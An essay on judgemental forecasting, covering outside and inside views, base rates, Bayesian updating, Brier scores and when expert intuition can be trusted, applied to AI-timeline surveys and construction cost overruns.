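# Outside views and ignorance priors for questions on which expert intuition is untrained

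## Base rates, priors and trained intuition

Judgemental forecasting means assigning probabilities to uncertain events when no settled formula gives the answer. Forecasters can usually draw on a record of how similar cases turned out and on the judgement of people who know the field. Some questions offer neither, such as how capable a machine could become after overtaking the best human, and forecasters disagree about what an estimate should then be based on. Much of the vocabulary they use in that disagreement goes back to a committee that set out to write a school textbook.

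### The curriculum committee

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to write a curriculum on judgement and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of Friday meetings the team had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman recalls asking everyone to write down privately how long they would need to get a finished draft to the Ministry of Education. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years and clustered around two.

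Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, a specialist in curriculum development and dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education, about other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch. Fox could think of quite a few. He said that about 40% of them had never finished, and that the rest had taken seven to ten years from a comparable stage. When Kahneman asked how the present team compared in skills and resources, Fox said it was slightly below average. Fox already knew this record when he wrote down his own estimate minutes earlier, but he had not thought to consult it, and his estimate was in the same optimistic range as everyone else's.

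The team debated this for a few minutes and carried on. The book took eight more years. By then Kahneman had left Israel and the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used the text.

The members' own estimates are an example of the **inside view**, a forecast built from the details and causes of the particular case. They knew how many chapters they planned and how long the first two had taken, and they extrapolated, perhaps adding a few months for safety. Kahneman thinks the early chapters were easier than the rest and that the team was most committed when it wrote them. The later delays came from divorces, illnesses and trouble with bureaucracies, which the members could not have listed in advance. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), a technical report for the US Defense Department's research agency, explains that such forecasts tend to be too short because,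 although each possible disturbance is unlikely, the chance that at least one occurs may be large. If a project faces ten independent hazards, each with a 10% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. People who go through a plan step by step rarely calculate this combined risk.

Fox's second answer took the **outside view**, a forecast built from the statistics of similar cases. Those cases make up the **comparison class** (many writers say "reference class"), and the **base rate** is how often an outcome occurred within it. Here the base rate of failure was 40%. The 1977 report used the terms "internal" and "external" approaches. Later forecasters quote the narrow definition from Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), in which the forecaster sets aside the details of the case and does not try to work out its future course.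 People have since applied the label to trend extrapolation, deference to experts and distrust of strange ideas, and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Taboo "Outside View"*, wants them to stop. The narrow sense is more useful for what follows.

Kahneman calls the accuracy of the outside-view forecast in this case "surely a fluke" and does not count it as evidence for the method. Fox's survey was one man's recollection. Kahneman claims only that a properly chosen comparison class shows roughly where the answer lies, and can reveal that an inside-view forecast is nowhere near it. This weaker claim is easier to defend, but it depends a good deal on how the class is chosen.

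### How evidence moves a prior

A **prior** is the set of probabilities a forecaster holds before taking some piece of evidence into account. It often comes from a base rate, but it can also come from a formal rule or a hunch. Kahneman and Tversky point out that information counts as base-rate data because it describes outcomes in similar cases, whereas a prior is whatever the forecaster learns first.

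Evidence should change a prior probability according to Bayes' rule, which is simplest in odds. The new odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the event will happen divided by its probability if the event will not. Fox's figures give prior odds of failure of 40 to 60, or 2:3. He also remarked that the team was slightly below average. If we suppose, purely for illustration, that teams that go on to fail are described this way 1.5 times as often as teams that finish, the new odds are 2 × 1.5 to 3, or 1:1, and the probability of failure rises from 40% to 50%.

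Suppose a second forecaster starts from the committee's mood before Fox spoke, when nobody had considered failure, and takes that to mean a 2% chance of failure. The prior odds are 1:49, and the same remark raises them to 1.5:49, or about 3%. Both forecasters have handled the evidence correctly, yet they end up 47 percentage points apart. A great deal of strong evidence would bring their forecasts together, but weak evidence leaves each close to its starting point. When there is hardly any evidence, the forecast therefore depends almost entirely on the choice of prior.

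Quantities need a slightly different treatment. Kahneman and Tversky imagine a publisher's expert whose intuition says that a new book will sell 12,000 copies, when books of its kind average 4,000. How far should the forecast move from the average towards the intuition? Their answer is that it depends on how well such intuitions have predicted sales. If the expert can pick the better seller in a proportion p of pairs of manuscripts, then 2p − 1 gives a rough index of predictive accuracy, running from 0 at coin-tossing level to 1 for perfection. At 80% of pairs the index is 0.6, and the corrected forecast is

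4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

An expert who did no better than a coin toss would get an index of zero, and the forecast would be the class average of 4,000, however vivid the expert's impression. Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that nobody had systematically tested the procedure. It also requires an average for the class and some measure of the expert's past success. Where no record of past predictions exists, they say, the forecaster must estimate that success subjectively, and they warn that hindsight and memorable successes will push the estimate too high.

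### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is **calibrated** if events to which she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and so on for other probabilities. Checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) checked 85 rain forecasts from the US Weather Bureau. When the stated chance of rain was below 20%, rain followed in 7% of cases, which is about right. When it was 80% or more, rain followed only half the time. Rain was more common when the stated chance was higher, so the forecasts carried information even though the high ones were poorly calibrated.

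Most people are too sure of their estimates. In the studies that Kahneman and Tversky review, researchers asked people for ranges that had a 98% chance of containing some unknown quantity. The true value should have fallen outside the range 2% of the time, but it typically did so more than 25% of the time. People did worse when they knew less about the quantity. When they estimated the distance between London and Tel Aviv, the true value fell outside 15% of the ranges. For New Delhi and Peking, which are almost the same distance apart but were less familiar to the respondents, it fell outside 28%. Respondents gave wider ranges for the less familiar distance, but not wide enough. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature were the exception, and missed at almost exactly the intended rate. Kahneman and Tversky attribute this to repetition and prompt feedback, since forecasters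 see the same patterns recur and soon learn what followed.

The **Brier score** puts a series of probability forecasts on a single scale. For each possible outcome, take the probability stated, subtract 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it did not, and square the result. Add up these squares for each occasion and average over all occasions:

Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ (fᵢⱼ − Eᵢⱼ)²

Here n is the number of occasions, fᵢⱼ is the probability given to outcome j on occasion i, and Eᵢⱼ is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it didn't. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2, which is the worst possible. A forecast of 70% rain and 30% no rain scores (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18 if it rains, and 0.98 if it stays dry. For yes-or-no questions, many later writers count only the term for one outcome, such as rain, which halves every score. Always answering 50% then scores 0.25 instead of 0.5, so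 a Brier score means little unless the reader knows which version was used.

Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42 by reporting 70%. Rounding up to 100% gives an expected score of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, which is worse.

In Brier's own example, ten forecasts together scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart and said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Saying 20% every time would have scored 0.44. Brier concluded that a forecaster with no skill does best to state the base rate. Such a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella today, so calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. This strategy also requires that there be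 a base rate to state.

### Questions with no record and no trained experts

The committee had a record of similar outcomes to consult once somebody asked for it, but some problems have little or no such record. Kahneman and Tversky called these problems "essentially unique" and gave as examples the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 and the date of an effective cure for leukaemia. They wrote that the expert must answer such questions from the particulars of the case alone, and they had also found that people who rely on particulars are overconfident.

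Expert judgement could fill the gap if it were **trained intuition**, quick judgement shaped by many cases with clear feedback. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) lists two requirements for it, a regular environment and a chance to learn that environment. We can therefore ask of any forecasting question whether there is a record of similar cases and whether outcomes have corrected the experts. The answers differ considerably across four examples.

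| Question | Record of similar cases | Experts corrected by outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Next year's sales of an established product | Yes | Yes, every year |
| The cost of a planned bridge | Yes | Seldom, and late |
| The next top score on an AI benchmark | A short series that keeps moving | Yes, but over few rounds |
| The abilities of a machine far beyond any human | None of the same kind | No |

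Sales are the comfortable case. The company has past figures, and a manager who guesses badly finds out within twelve months.

A bridge looks unique to its designers because it has its own river, soil and politics, and construction takes so long that a planner may see only a few projects through to the final bill. But a forecaster can make the question tractable by asking what percentage the cost will exceed the budget by, because that quantity can be compared across very different projects. In *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg reports an average cost overrun of 33.8% for 33 bridges and tunnels. The standard deviation is 62.4 percentage points, so the average is a poor guide to any single bridge and the forecaster needs the whole distribution. According to *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013), Britain's Department for Transport and Treasury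 decided in 2004 to use comparison classes of completed projects when appraising large transport schemes. As with the textbook, the record can stand in for the experts' feel for the case, which may be poor.

Forecasters who predict scores on AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems for comparing systems, learn of their mistakes quickly because results arrive soon. But the scores tend to climb over time, so it is more natural to ask whether the climb will continue than how often something happened in the past. That is trend extrapolation, a different method from applying a fixed base rate.

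The last question fails both tests. Nobody has seen such a machine, so there are no earlier ones to count, and no expert has ever learned whether a forecast about one was right. People produce numbers anyway, because some arguments need them. Tom Davidson, a researcher who models how fast AI might improve itself, needed to estimate how far AI software could ultimately exceed the efficiency of the human brain. Replying to a critic of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, he explained that he had interviewed people about possible improvements, asked them to guess the size of the gains, and had others review the results. He called the resulting limits "especially speculative" and agreed that the range should have been much wider. It is hard to see how he could have consulted experts better, but no outcome had ever trained their guesses, and the reviewers had no outcomes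 to check them against.

A lack of experience makes both the outside view and the inside view harder to trust. Kokotajlo reports hearing that any attempt to understand the "takeoff" of artificial general intelligence (a rapid rise in the power of machines with broad human-like ability) must use the outside view, because no one has ever seen one. He thought this was backwards, since the outside view would work far better with many past takeoffs to count. He is right about the statistics, as Fox's numbers were useful because there had been other teams. But the same lack of experience leaves the inside view unchecked, so his reply does not settle which method to use. People also claim uniqueness too readily. Kahneman and Lovallo describe a strong tendency among decision makers to treat their problems as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, as the textbook team did until Kahneman put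 his question to Fox.

Forecasters have four main approaches for when both tests fail. Supporters of comparison classes would start from the nearest available cases, however loose the likeness, and adjust from there. Supporters of ignorance priors would use a formal rule to choose starting probabilities that reflect knowing almost nothing, then update them on evidence. Supporters of causal models would explicitly model the mechanism that would produce the outcome because, they argue, a new mechanism can make old frequencies irrelevant. Supporters of imprecise probability would give a range of probabilities because they think the evidence is too thin to single one out.

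## When expert intuition can be trusted

A simpler alternative to these four approaches is to ask people who know the field and accept their answer, which sometimes works very well. Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein, who initially expected to disagree, spent several years working out when it does.

### Two psychologists with opposite experience

Klein had spent much of his career studying cases in which intuition succeeded. In the 1980s he and two colleagues studied the commanders of firefighting companies and found that, under pressure, they usually thought of only one option, rather than choosing between two as the researchers had expected. That option came from patterns the commanders had absorbed over more than a decade of fires. They imagined carrying it out, tried to fix any flaw they saw, and moved on to another option only if they couldn't. Other researchers in the same tradition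 interviewed nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could spot a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. The nurses could not at first explain how, but when interviewers took them through particular incidents, they identified a range of cues. Some of these had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

Kahneman's formative experience was assessing candidates for officer training as a young psychologist in the Israeli army. He came away from each interview convinced that he knew how the candidate would turn out. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, yet he still felt sure about each new candidate. He had also read Paul Meehl's 1954 review of about 20 studies, in which simple statistical formulas beat human judges, mostly clinical psychologists,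 in almost every case. Lewis Goldberg later asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from personality tests and fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements. Each formula only applied that clinician's own habits the same way every time, but on new cases it was nearly always more accurate than the clinician.

The two camps disagreed partly because they held experts to different standards. Klein's colleagues compare a professional with the best people in the profession, while Kahneman's compare the professional with the best available statistical model. Both camps could be right about the same clinician, who may be the best in the hospital and still be less accurate than a formula.

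### Valid cues and feedback

Kahneman and Klein explained skilled intuition using Herbert Simon's account, in which intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation brings back information stored in memory, and that information supplies the answer. On this account, a nurse senses that a baby is ill in much the same way as anyone notices that a friend looks tired.

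Simon's account explains the two conditions for trained intuition. A regular environment supplies valid cues, which are stable relationships between what the expert can observe and what happens next. Long practice with quick, clear feedback lets the expert learn them. A burning building probably shows signs before it collapses, but there are probably no public signs of where a share price will go, because traders would already have acted on them and moved the price. Cues can be valid without giving certainty. Good poker players lose many hands, but they can still learn which bets are favourable.

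Kahneman and Klein put long-range political forecasting at the other extreme. They cite Philip Tetlock's finding that experienced specialists did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers, and they attribute this to the environment. If the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, they argue, the twentieth century would have been very different, in ways nobody can specify.

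James Shanteau reviewed the evidence profession by profession in 1992. He found expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, soil judges and insurance analysts. He found poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, college admissions officers, court judges and intelligence analysts. The first group's work tends to have more predictable outcomes and better feedback, while the two groups do not obviously differ in intelligence or length of service.

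*Educating Intuition* (2001), by the psychologist Robin Hogarth, distinguishes kind learning environments, where feedback is plentiful and accurate and experience improves judgement, from wicked ones, where feedback is missing or misleading and experience can make judgement worse. Kahneman and Klein repeat his example of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and his predictions kept coming true because he spread the disease by not washing his hands between patients. Misleading feedback like this gives a forecaster reason to become more confident in bad judgements, while a lack of feedback only prevents learning.

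### Why felt confidence is a poor guide

Kahneman and Klein conclude that skilled and unskilled intuitions feel the same. In both cases an answer comes to mind, usually only one, and the person can't tell from the answer itself whether it came from long experience or from a mental shortcut.

Anchoring is one of the mental shortcuts that matter for forecasts. Suppose one group is asked whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, and another group is asked the same question about $30,000. Both groups then estimate the average price. Their estimates can be expected to differ by about $35,000, half the difference between the two starting figures. The high figure makes people think of Mercedes and BMWs, and the low one makes them think of Volkswagens, so the groups are averaging different cars. Participants confidently deny that the first question affected them.

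The other is attribute substitution, in which people answer an easier question than the one they were asked. When told that a student called Julie read fluently at four, most people guess that her university grades are about as impressive as her early reading. The correlation is too weak to justify that guess, but people make it because judging how precocious Julie was is easier than predicting her grades.

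Confidence often depends on how consistent the available information is, so a small amount of evidence that all points the same way can make a person very sure. Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly that people who can construct a simple, coherent story will feel confident no matter how poorly grounded it is. Stories about the distant future are especially easy to keep coherent because no outcome has yet contradicted them.

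Kahneman and Klein still disagreed somewhat after their joint paper. In the same interview, Kahneman said he would trust intuition less than Klein does when a problem is unique or nearly so. Klein would treat a hunch as one important piece of data and then deliberately test it. If the question has no precedent, though, it is hard to say how he would test it.

### Skill at one part of a job

Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal among professionals. An auditor may be excellent with accounts receivable but much weaker at detecting fraud. Weather forecasters predict routine temperature and rain better than hail. A financial analyst may judge a firm's commercial prospects well but have no skill in judging whether its shares are underpriced.

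The analyst is the worrying case, because the short-term and long-term tasks draw on the same knowledge and feel alike. Kahneman thinks this explains a good deal of professional overconfidence. Experts gain confidence from feedback on short-term tasks, then carry it over to long-term judgements, where feedback is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". The experts Klein studied seemed less prone to this. Engineers and weather forecasters tend to refuse questions outside their competence, perhaps because their mistakes have direct consequences for them. Researchers seldom face such consequences for giving a bad date for an event several decades away.

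### Three questions for an AI researcher

"Do AI researchers have good intuitions about AI?" is therefore too broad a question. The answer should depend on what they are predicting.

Someone who trains small models for a living changes a setting, guesses the effect and sees the result within hours or days. Over a few years, that can amount to thousands of corrected guesses, and similar changes often have similar effects. Both conditions for trusting intuition, repeated feedback and a regular environment, are therefore met, and a laboratory should take it seriously when such a person expects a planned run to fail.

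Next year's models are harder to predict, because a researcher gets only one round of feedback a year and the methods change between rounds. But forecasters can sometimes learn of their errors sooner. For AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), 421 respondents, not necessarily AI researchers, forecast AI progress to the end of 2025, including the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard original mathematics problems. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and o3's reported score of 24% already exceeded the median forecast made before the announcement. Respondents therefore learned within weeks that this forecast was about a year too slow. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an essay by an academic AI researcher, describes the field as having recently learned that some approaches work much better than people expected. People who repeatedly learn that they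 have erred in the same direction can in principle adjust.

Neither condition holds for machines far beyond human ability, and forecasters get very little feedback even on the nearer question of when human-level AI will arrive. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) describes an earlier survey in which Vincent Müller and the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked 170 people working in AI that question. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2022. It had not arrived by the end of that year. A respondent who had said 1% gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.99, against 0.90 for one who had said 10%. That is a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, so hardly anybody had reason to change their mind.

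University researchers have also had little practice at forecasting. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* notes that the "AI winters", when the field had a bad name for overpromising, left academics averse to speculation and attached to rigorous present results. That was a reasonable way to restore the field's reputation, but it makes academia a mildly wicked environment in Hogarth's terms. Colleagues frown on bold forecasts long before anyone knows whether they were right, so researchers learn to be cautious without learning to be accurate.

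Psychologists' standard remedy for weak intuition is to replace it with a formula. Kahneman and Klein cite an analysis of 136 comparisons, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, in which formulas were more accurate in 63, human judges were more accurate in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. The formulas were often wrong too, but they used weak cues consistently. But building a formula requires a body of similar cases, which unprecedented questions lack, and some assurance that changing conditions will not make the formula obsolete.

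### What researchers answer when asked

AI researchers give long-range forecasts when asked, and we can check these for consistency long before we can check them for accuracy. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" is reached when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labour" is reached when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both definitions concern feasibility, not adoption. Because an occupation is largely a set of tasks, the second milestone should come at about the same time as the first, or earlier.

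AI Impacts asked some respondents about tasks and others about occupations. It then combined the answers into a single forecast for each milestone and found the year in which the probability reached 50%.

| Survey carried out | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years | Ratio of waiting times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 3.7 |
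| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 3.9 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 4.1 |

The first row comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), for which 21% of 1,634 invited researchers replied. Those who replied put the 50% point 45 years away for tasks and 122 years away for occupations. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the October 2023 survey, the largest of the four. People with strong views may be more likely to answer a voluntary survey, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates.

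AI Impacts published its most recent results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, about 21 months after collecting them. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. Portfolio also reports that AI Impacts does not know why the two forecast dates are so far apart, though it thinks differences in definition and wording may partly explain the gap.

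The gap in years has shrunk since 2022 mostly because both dates have moved closer to the present, so it shows little progress towards consistency. Asking about occupations rather than tasks multiplied the expected wait by 2.7 in the 2016 survey and by 4.1 in the 2024 survey. The effect also appears at lower probabilities. In 2023, respondents put a 10% chance at 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations, waits of 4 and 14 years.

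Anchoring could explain why well-informed people gave such different answers to two questions that they would probably agree are closely linked, though nobody has shown that it does. The word "task" may bring to mind things that machines already do or nearly do, and "occupation" may bring to mind surgeons and chief executives, much as the first price made people think of one sort of car or another.

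The surveys also varied the form of the question. AI Impacts gave some respondents a probability, such as 50%, and asked how many years it would take for the milestone to become that likely. It gave others a number of years and asked for the probability. Someone with a settled opinion who expects a 50% chance within 40 years should also say 50% when asked about 40 years. But respondents who were given the years tended to imply later dates. The published dates combine both forms, so a survey that used only one would have produced different dates.

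Changes over time are weaker evidence of instability than the gap between tasks and occupations. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for tasks moved 13 years closer and the date for occupations 48 years closer. But ChatGPT came out between the surveys, and people who learn something surprising ought to revise their forecasts. News can't explain the gap between tasks and occupations, because both groups answered at the same time and had the same news. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of some of the 2016 respondents, whose combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence had moved later, from 2062 to 2076. Only a small part of the original sample took part again, so the shift may be noise.

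The answers also depend on which experts one asks. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), surveyed people at three AI conferences and found that the choice of conference had a statistically significant effect on every forecast. People at the conference on human-level AI expected it sooner and were less uncertain. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a similar divide among 25 leading researchers interviewed in 2025, with academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Company researchers may know more, since they see systems before release. People who already expect explosive growth may also be keener to work at these companies.

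Answers were more consistent when the 2023 survey asked about human extinction or something similarly bad. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods points out that the survey asked this in four different ways, and the median was 5% for three versions and 10% for the other. So wording does not always change the answers much, which counts against dismissing the surveys wholesale. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and "small but worth worrying about" comes out as 5% or 10% under almost any wording. The median answer to the general question had also doubled from 5% to 10% by the December 2024 survey. And consistency across wordings is not evidence of accuracy, since a whole profession can share the same untrained hunch.

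### An early comparison with the public

If AI researchers' long-range forecasts rest on little more than hunches, they should resemble the forecasts of outsiders. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tried to check this in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012) by collecting predictions, going back to the 1950s, of when human-level AI would arrive. They concluded that the dates experts gave were much like those non-experts gave.

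In 2016 Grace reported that the comparison rested on a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Breezyscroll, a news site, still repeated a stronger version of the claim when it covered the 2023 survey, reporting that 2012 research had found experts' long-term predictions no more accurate than public opinion. Even without the error, the comparison could not have shown this, because human-level AI had not arrived. Armstrong and Sotala could compare the dates people gave but could not tell whose were closest. Agreement between experts and the public would not have shown that the experts were wrong.

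### Knowledge, argument and the carry-over of skill

Experts may still know things about very powerful machines even if they lack trained intuition about them. Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to judgements that simply come to mind. A researcher who argues from measured trends, or from the energy a computation requires, is instead reasoning in steps that other people can check. Similarly, an engineer who has never seen a bridge of a certain length can still calculate that a given cable would snap.

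I accept this for written arguments, but it is a weaker defense of the survey dates. A researcher working from an explicit model of automation would probably notice that occupations consist of tasks, and would give similar dates for both. The large gap between the dates suggests that many respondents were reporting an impression. Impressions can also be hidden in written arguments, since a long calculation may depend on one unmeasured quantity that somebody had to guess.

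Another reply is that experts' skill on near-term questions may partly carry over to more distant ones. Far more capable machines will presumably be developed from the models of the next few years, so someone who understands why current methods fail may foresee more of that development than an outsider. This is plausible, but Kahneman's financial analysts are a warning, because they too had real skill at a neighbouring task and it did not carry over.

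Forecasters could find out how much short-range skill carries over to longer forecasts by scoring the same people at several distances. Suppose a few hundred researchers each forecast AI results one, three and ten years ahead. If those who do best at one year also do best at ten, some skill carries over. If the correlation weakens with distance, the rate at which it weakens suggests how far ahead to trust anyone's forecasts. As controls, the study would need a simple extrapolation of past trends, which the researchers ought to beat, and a group of good general forecasters without special knowledge of AI. The second control is needed because a researcher who beats her colleagues at every distance may just be good at handling probabilities.

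Some of the data needed to check the accuracy of AI forecasts already exists. The 2016 survey respondents expected AI to reach 20 of 32 listed milestones within ten years, a period that ended in 2026. According to a Bloomberg article published in Greek by Insider.gr, the Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that collects numerical AI forecasts from experts, experienced forecasters and the public and measures their accuracy over time.

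A cheaper experiment would test whether argument can correct intuition. AI Impacts could ask each respondent to forecast dates for both tasks and occupations, point out any gap, and allow time to reconcile the dates. If most people settled on similar dates and gave reasons that persuaded others, their considered forecasts would deserve more weight than their first answers. Splitting the difference would only make their guesses consistent. Neither study could test forecasts about machines far more capable than any human. Even if one-year accuracy strongly predicted ten-year accuracy, that link would still have to be extrapolated beyond the longest forecast anyone had scored.

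## The case for starting from comparison classes

A forecaster can look up what happened in similar cases even when nobody has the experience to have a trained intuition about the question. Supporters of comparison classes think every forecast should start there. Kahneman and Lovallo argue that forecasts are too optimistic because people anchor them on plans and scenarios, and a plan mostly describes things going well. The outcomes of finished cases already include the effects of strikes, illnesses and quarrels that nobody foresaw, so the forecaster avoids the mistakes she could make in imagining such problems or judging her ability to cope with them.

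*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* claims that the method helps most with non-routine projects, which the people in charge have never attempted before. This makes it attractive for unfamiliar questions, because forecasters with little experience of their own have the most to gain from other people's experience.

### The procedure

Kahneman and Tversky divide their publisher's forecast into five steps. First, the publisher chooses a class. The author's earlier books are the closest match, but there may be only a few of them, and the new book could sell outside their range. The class of all hardback novels has plenty of cases but mixes very different books. Books on the same topic may be the best compromise. Second, the publisher finds the distribution of sales in that class, including the average and, for instance, the share of books that sell more than 15,000 copies. Third, the publisher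 uses the details of this book to estimate intuitively where it falls in the distribution. The last two steps are to judge how well such estimates have predicted sales and to correct this one accordingly.

Kahneman and Tversky suggest rephrasing questions that have no obvious comparison class. Their 1977 example is England's share of the world market for personalised urban transport systems in the year 2000, for which there were no past outcomes to look up. An analyst could instead ask how England's share would vary across many advanced technologies in 2000, and where transport would stand among them. England's existing shares, adjusted for the long-term trend in its trade, would give a rough answer.

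### How far to adjust

The correction that turned the publisher's 12,000 copies into 8,800 follows a general formula:

estimate = class mean + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class mean)

Here ρ is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes. The publisher's index of 0.6 was a rough substitute for it. We can try the formula on Kahneman's textbook team, which expected to need two years. The comparable teams that finished had taken seven to ten years, so we can use the midpoint, 8.5 years, as a rough class mean.

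| Correlation of past predictions with outcomes | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years |
| 0.6 | 4.6 years |
| 0.3 | 6.6 years |
| 0 | 8.5 years |

When ρ is zero, intuition has no effect on the forecast, so an optimist and a pessimist would have to give the same one. This is the formal basis for the claim that forecasters should rely on the class rather than on untrained intuition. If there is no record from which to calculate ρ, Kahneman and Tversky suggest comparing the question with others whose predictability is known, on a scale from temperature, which is highly predictable, to share prices, which are hard to predict. Supporters would put most questions about the distant future near share prices.

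If we measure both intuitions and outcomes in standard deviations from their own averages, the straight-line prediction with the smallest squared error is the intuition multiplied by the correlation, ρ. The formula above omits that conversion, so it relies on intuitive estimates having the same average and spread as outcomes. That condition roughly holds for an editor who thinks a manuscript is in the top 5% and therefore predicts sales in the top 5%.

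The simple formula assumes that guesses are right on average, which was probably not true for the textbook team. Suppose every curriculum team guesses about two years and those that finish take about 8.5. A guess of two years then carries no information about this team in particular, and the forecast should be 8.5 years however well guesses correlate with outcomes. When a whole profession errs in the same direction, the simple formula corrects too little, and the class average deserves more weight than it gets in the table.

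The correlation also determines how uncertain the forecaster should be. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range for a single case is √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the range for the whole class. A correlation of 0.4 narrows the range by only 8%, which many of Kahneman and Tversky's students found hard to believe. If the correlation is zero, the forecaster has to use the full range of the class.

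An expert might object that this procedure will hardly ever predict an exceptional outcome. Kahneman and Tversky agree, but reply that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly predicting many others. This reply works when false alarms do a lot of harm. When one missed disaster would do far more harm than many false alarms, the ends of the range matter more than the best single estimate, as they also recognise.

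### Cost overruns

Much of the practical evidence comes from construction. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, compare estimated and actual costs for 11,011 projects of 23 types. They exclude inflation and measure from the final decision to invest.

| Type of project | Projects | Average overrun | Share more than 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
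| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| Information technology | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |

The planners knew far more about each project than just its type, yet their estimates were too low on average for all 23 types. True overruns may be larger than those recorded, because organisations that keep and share good records are probably better run than most. Planners have not obviously learned from experience either, since *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* found no improvement in transport cost forecasts over 70 years.

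Britain's Department for Transport turned records like these into "uplifts", percentages that planners must add to their estimates. A rail scheme needs 40% for an even chance of staying within budget and 57% for an 80% chance. The first recorded use was on Edinburgh's Tram Line 2 in 2004. The promoter had added about 25% for contingencies and optimism to a base cost of £255 million, for a total of roughly £320 million. Ove Arup, a consultancy reviewing the plan for the Scottish Parliament, applied the uplifts to the base cost instead and got £357 million for an even chance and £400 million for an 80% chance. It thought even these figures were probably low, because the uplifts are meant for projects that are ready for approval and the tram had not reached that stage.

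A funder with many projects can use the 50% figure, because savings on some will offset overruns on others. Kahneman and Lovallo describe a second bias, in which people who consider each risky choice in isolation become too cautious because they overlook how far risks even out across many choices. A ministry that added 57% to every scheme in a large rail programme would correct for optimism but make this second mistake.

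Planners in the Netherlands, Hong Kong, Denmark and Switzerland have also used the method, according to *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (2016). *Survival of the Unfittest* names London's £16 billion Crossrail as the most expensive project to have gone through it. Adoption is weak evidence of accuracy. A proper test would compare final costs with the uplifted budgets. Even those results would be hard to interpret, because builders tend to spend any reserve they know about, so a project might hit its raised budget only because the budget had been raised.

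The overruns are also an imperfect measure of bad judgement. Flyvbjerg attributes part of them to promoters who deliberately understate costs to win funding, so the planners' private expectations may have been more accurate than their published ones. Comparison classes correct for lying as well as for honest optimism, which is useful to a finance ministry.

Students predicting their own marks have less reason to lie. In one experiment that Flyvbjerg describes, new students expected on average to do better than 84% of their peers. A second group answered questions about their own entrance scores and those of their peers, then rated themselves 20% lower. Being reminded of facts they already knew reduced their overconfidence but didn't eliminate it.

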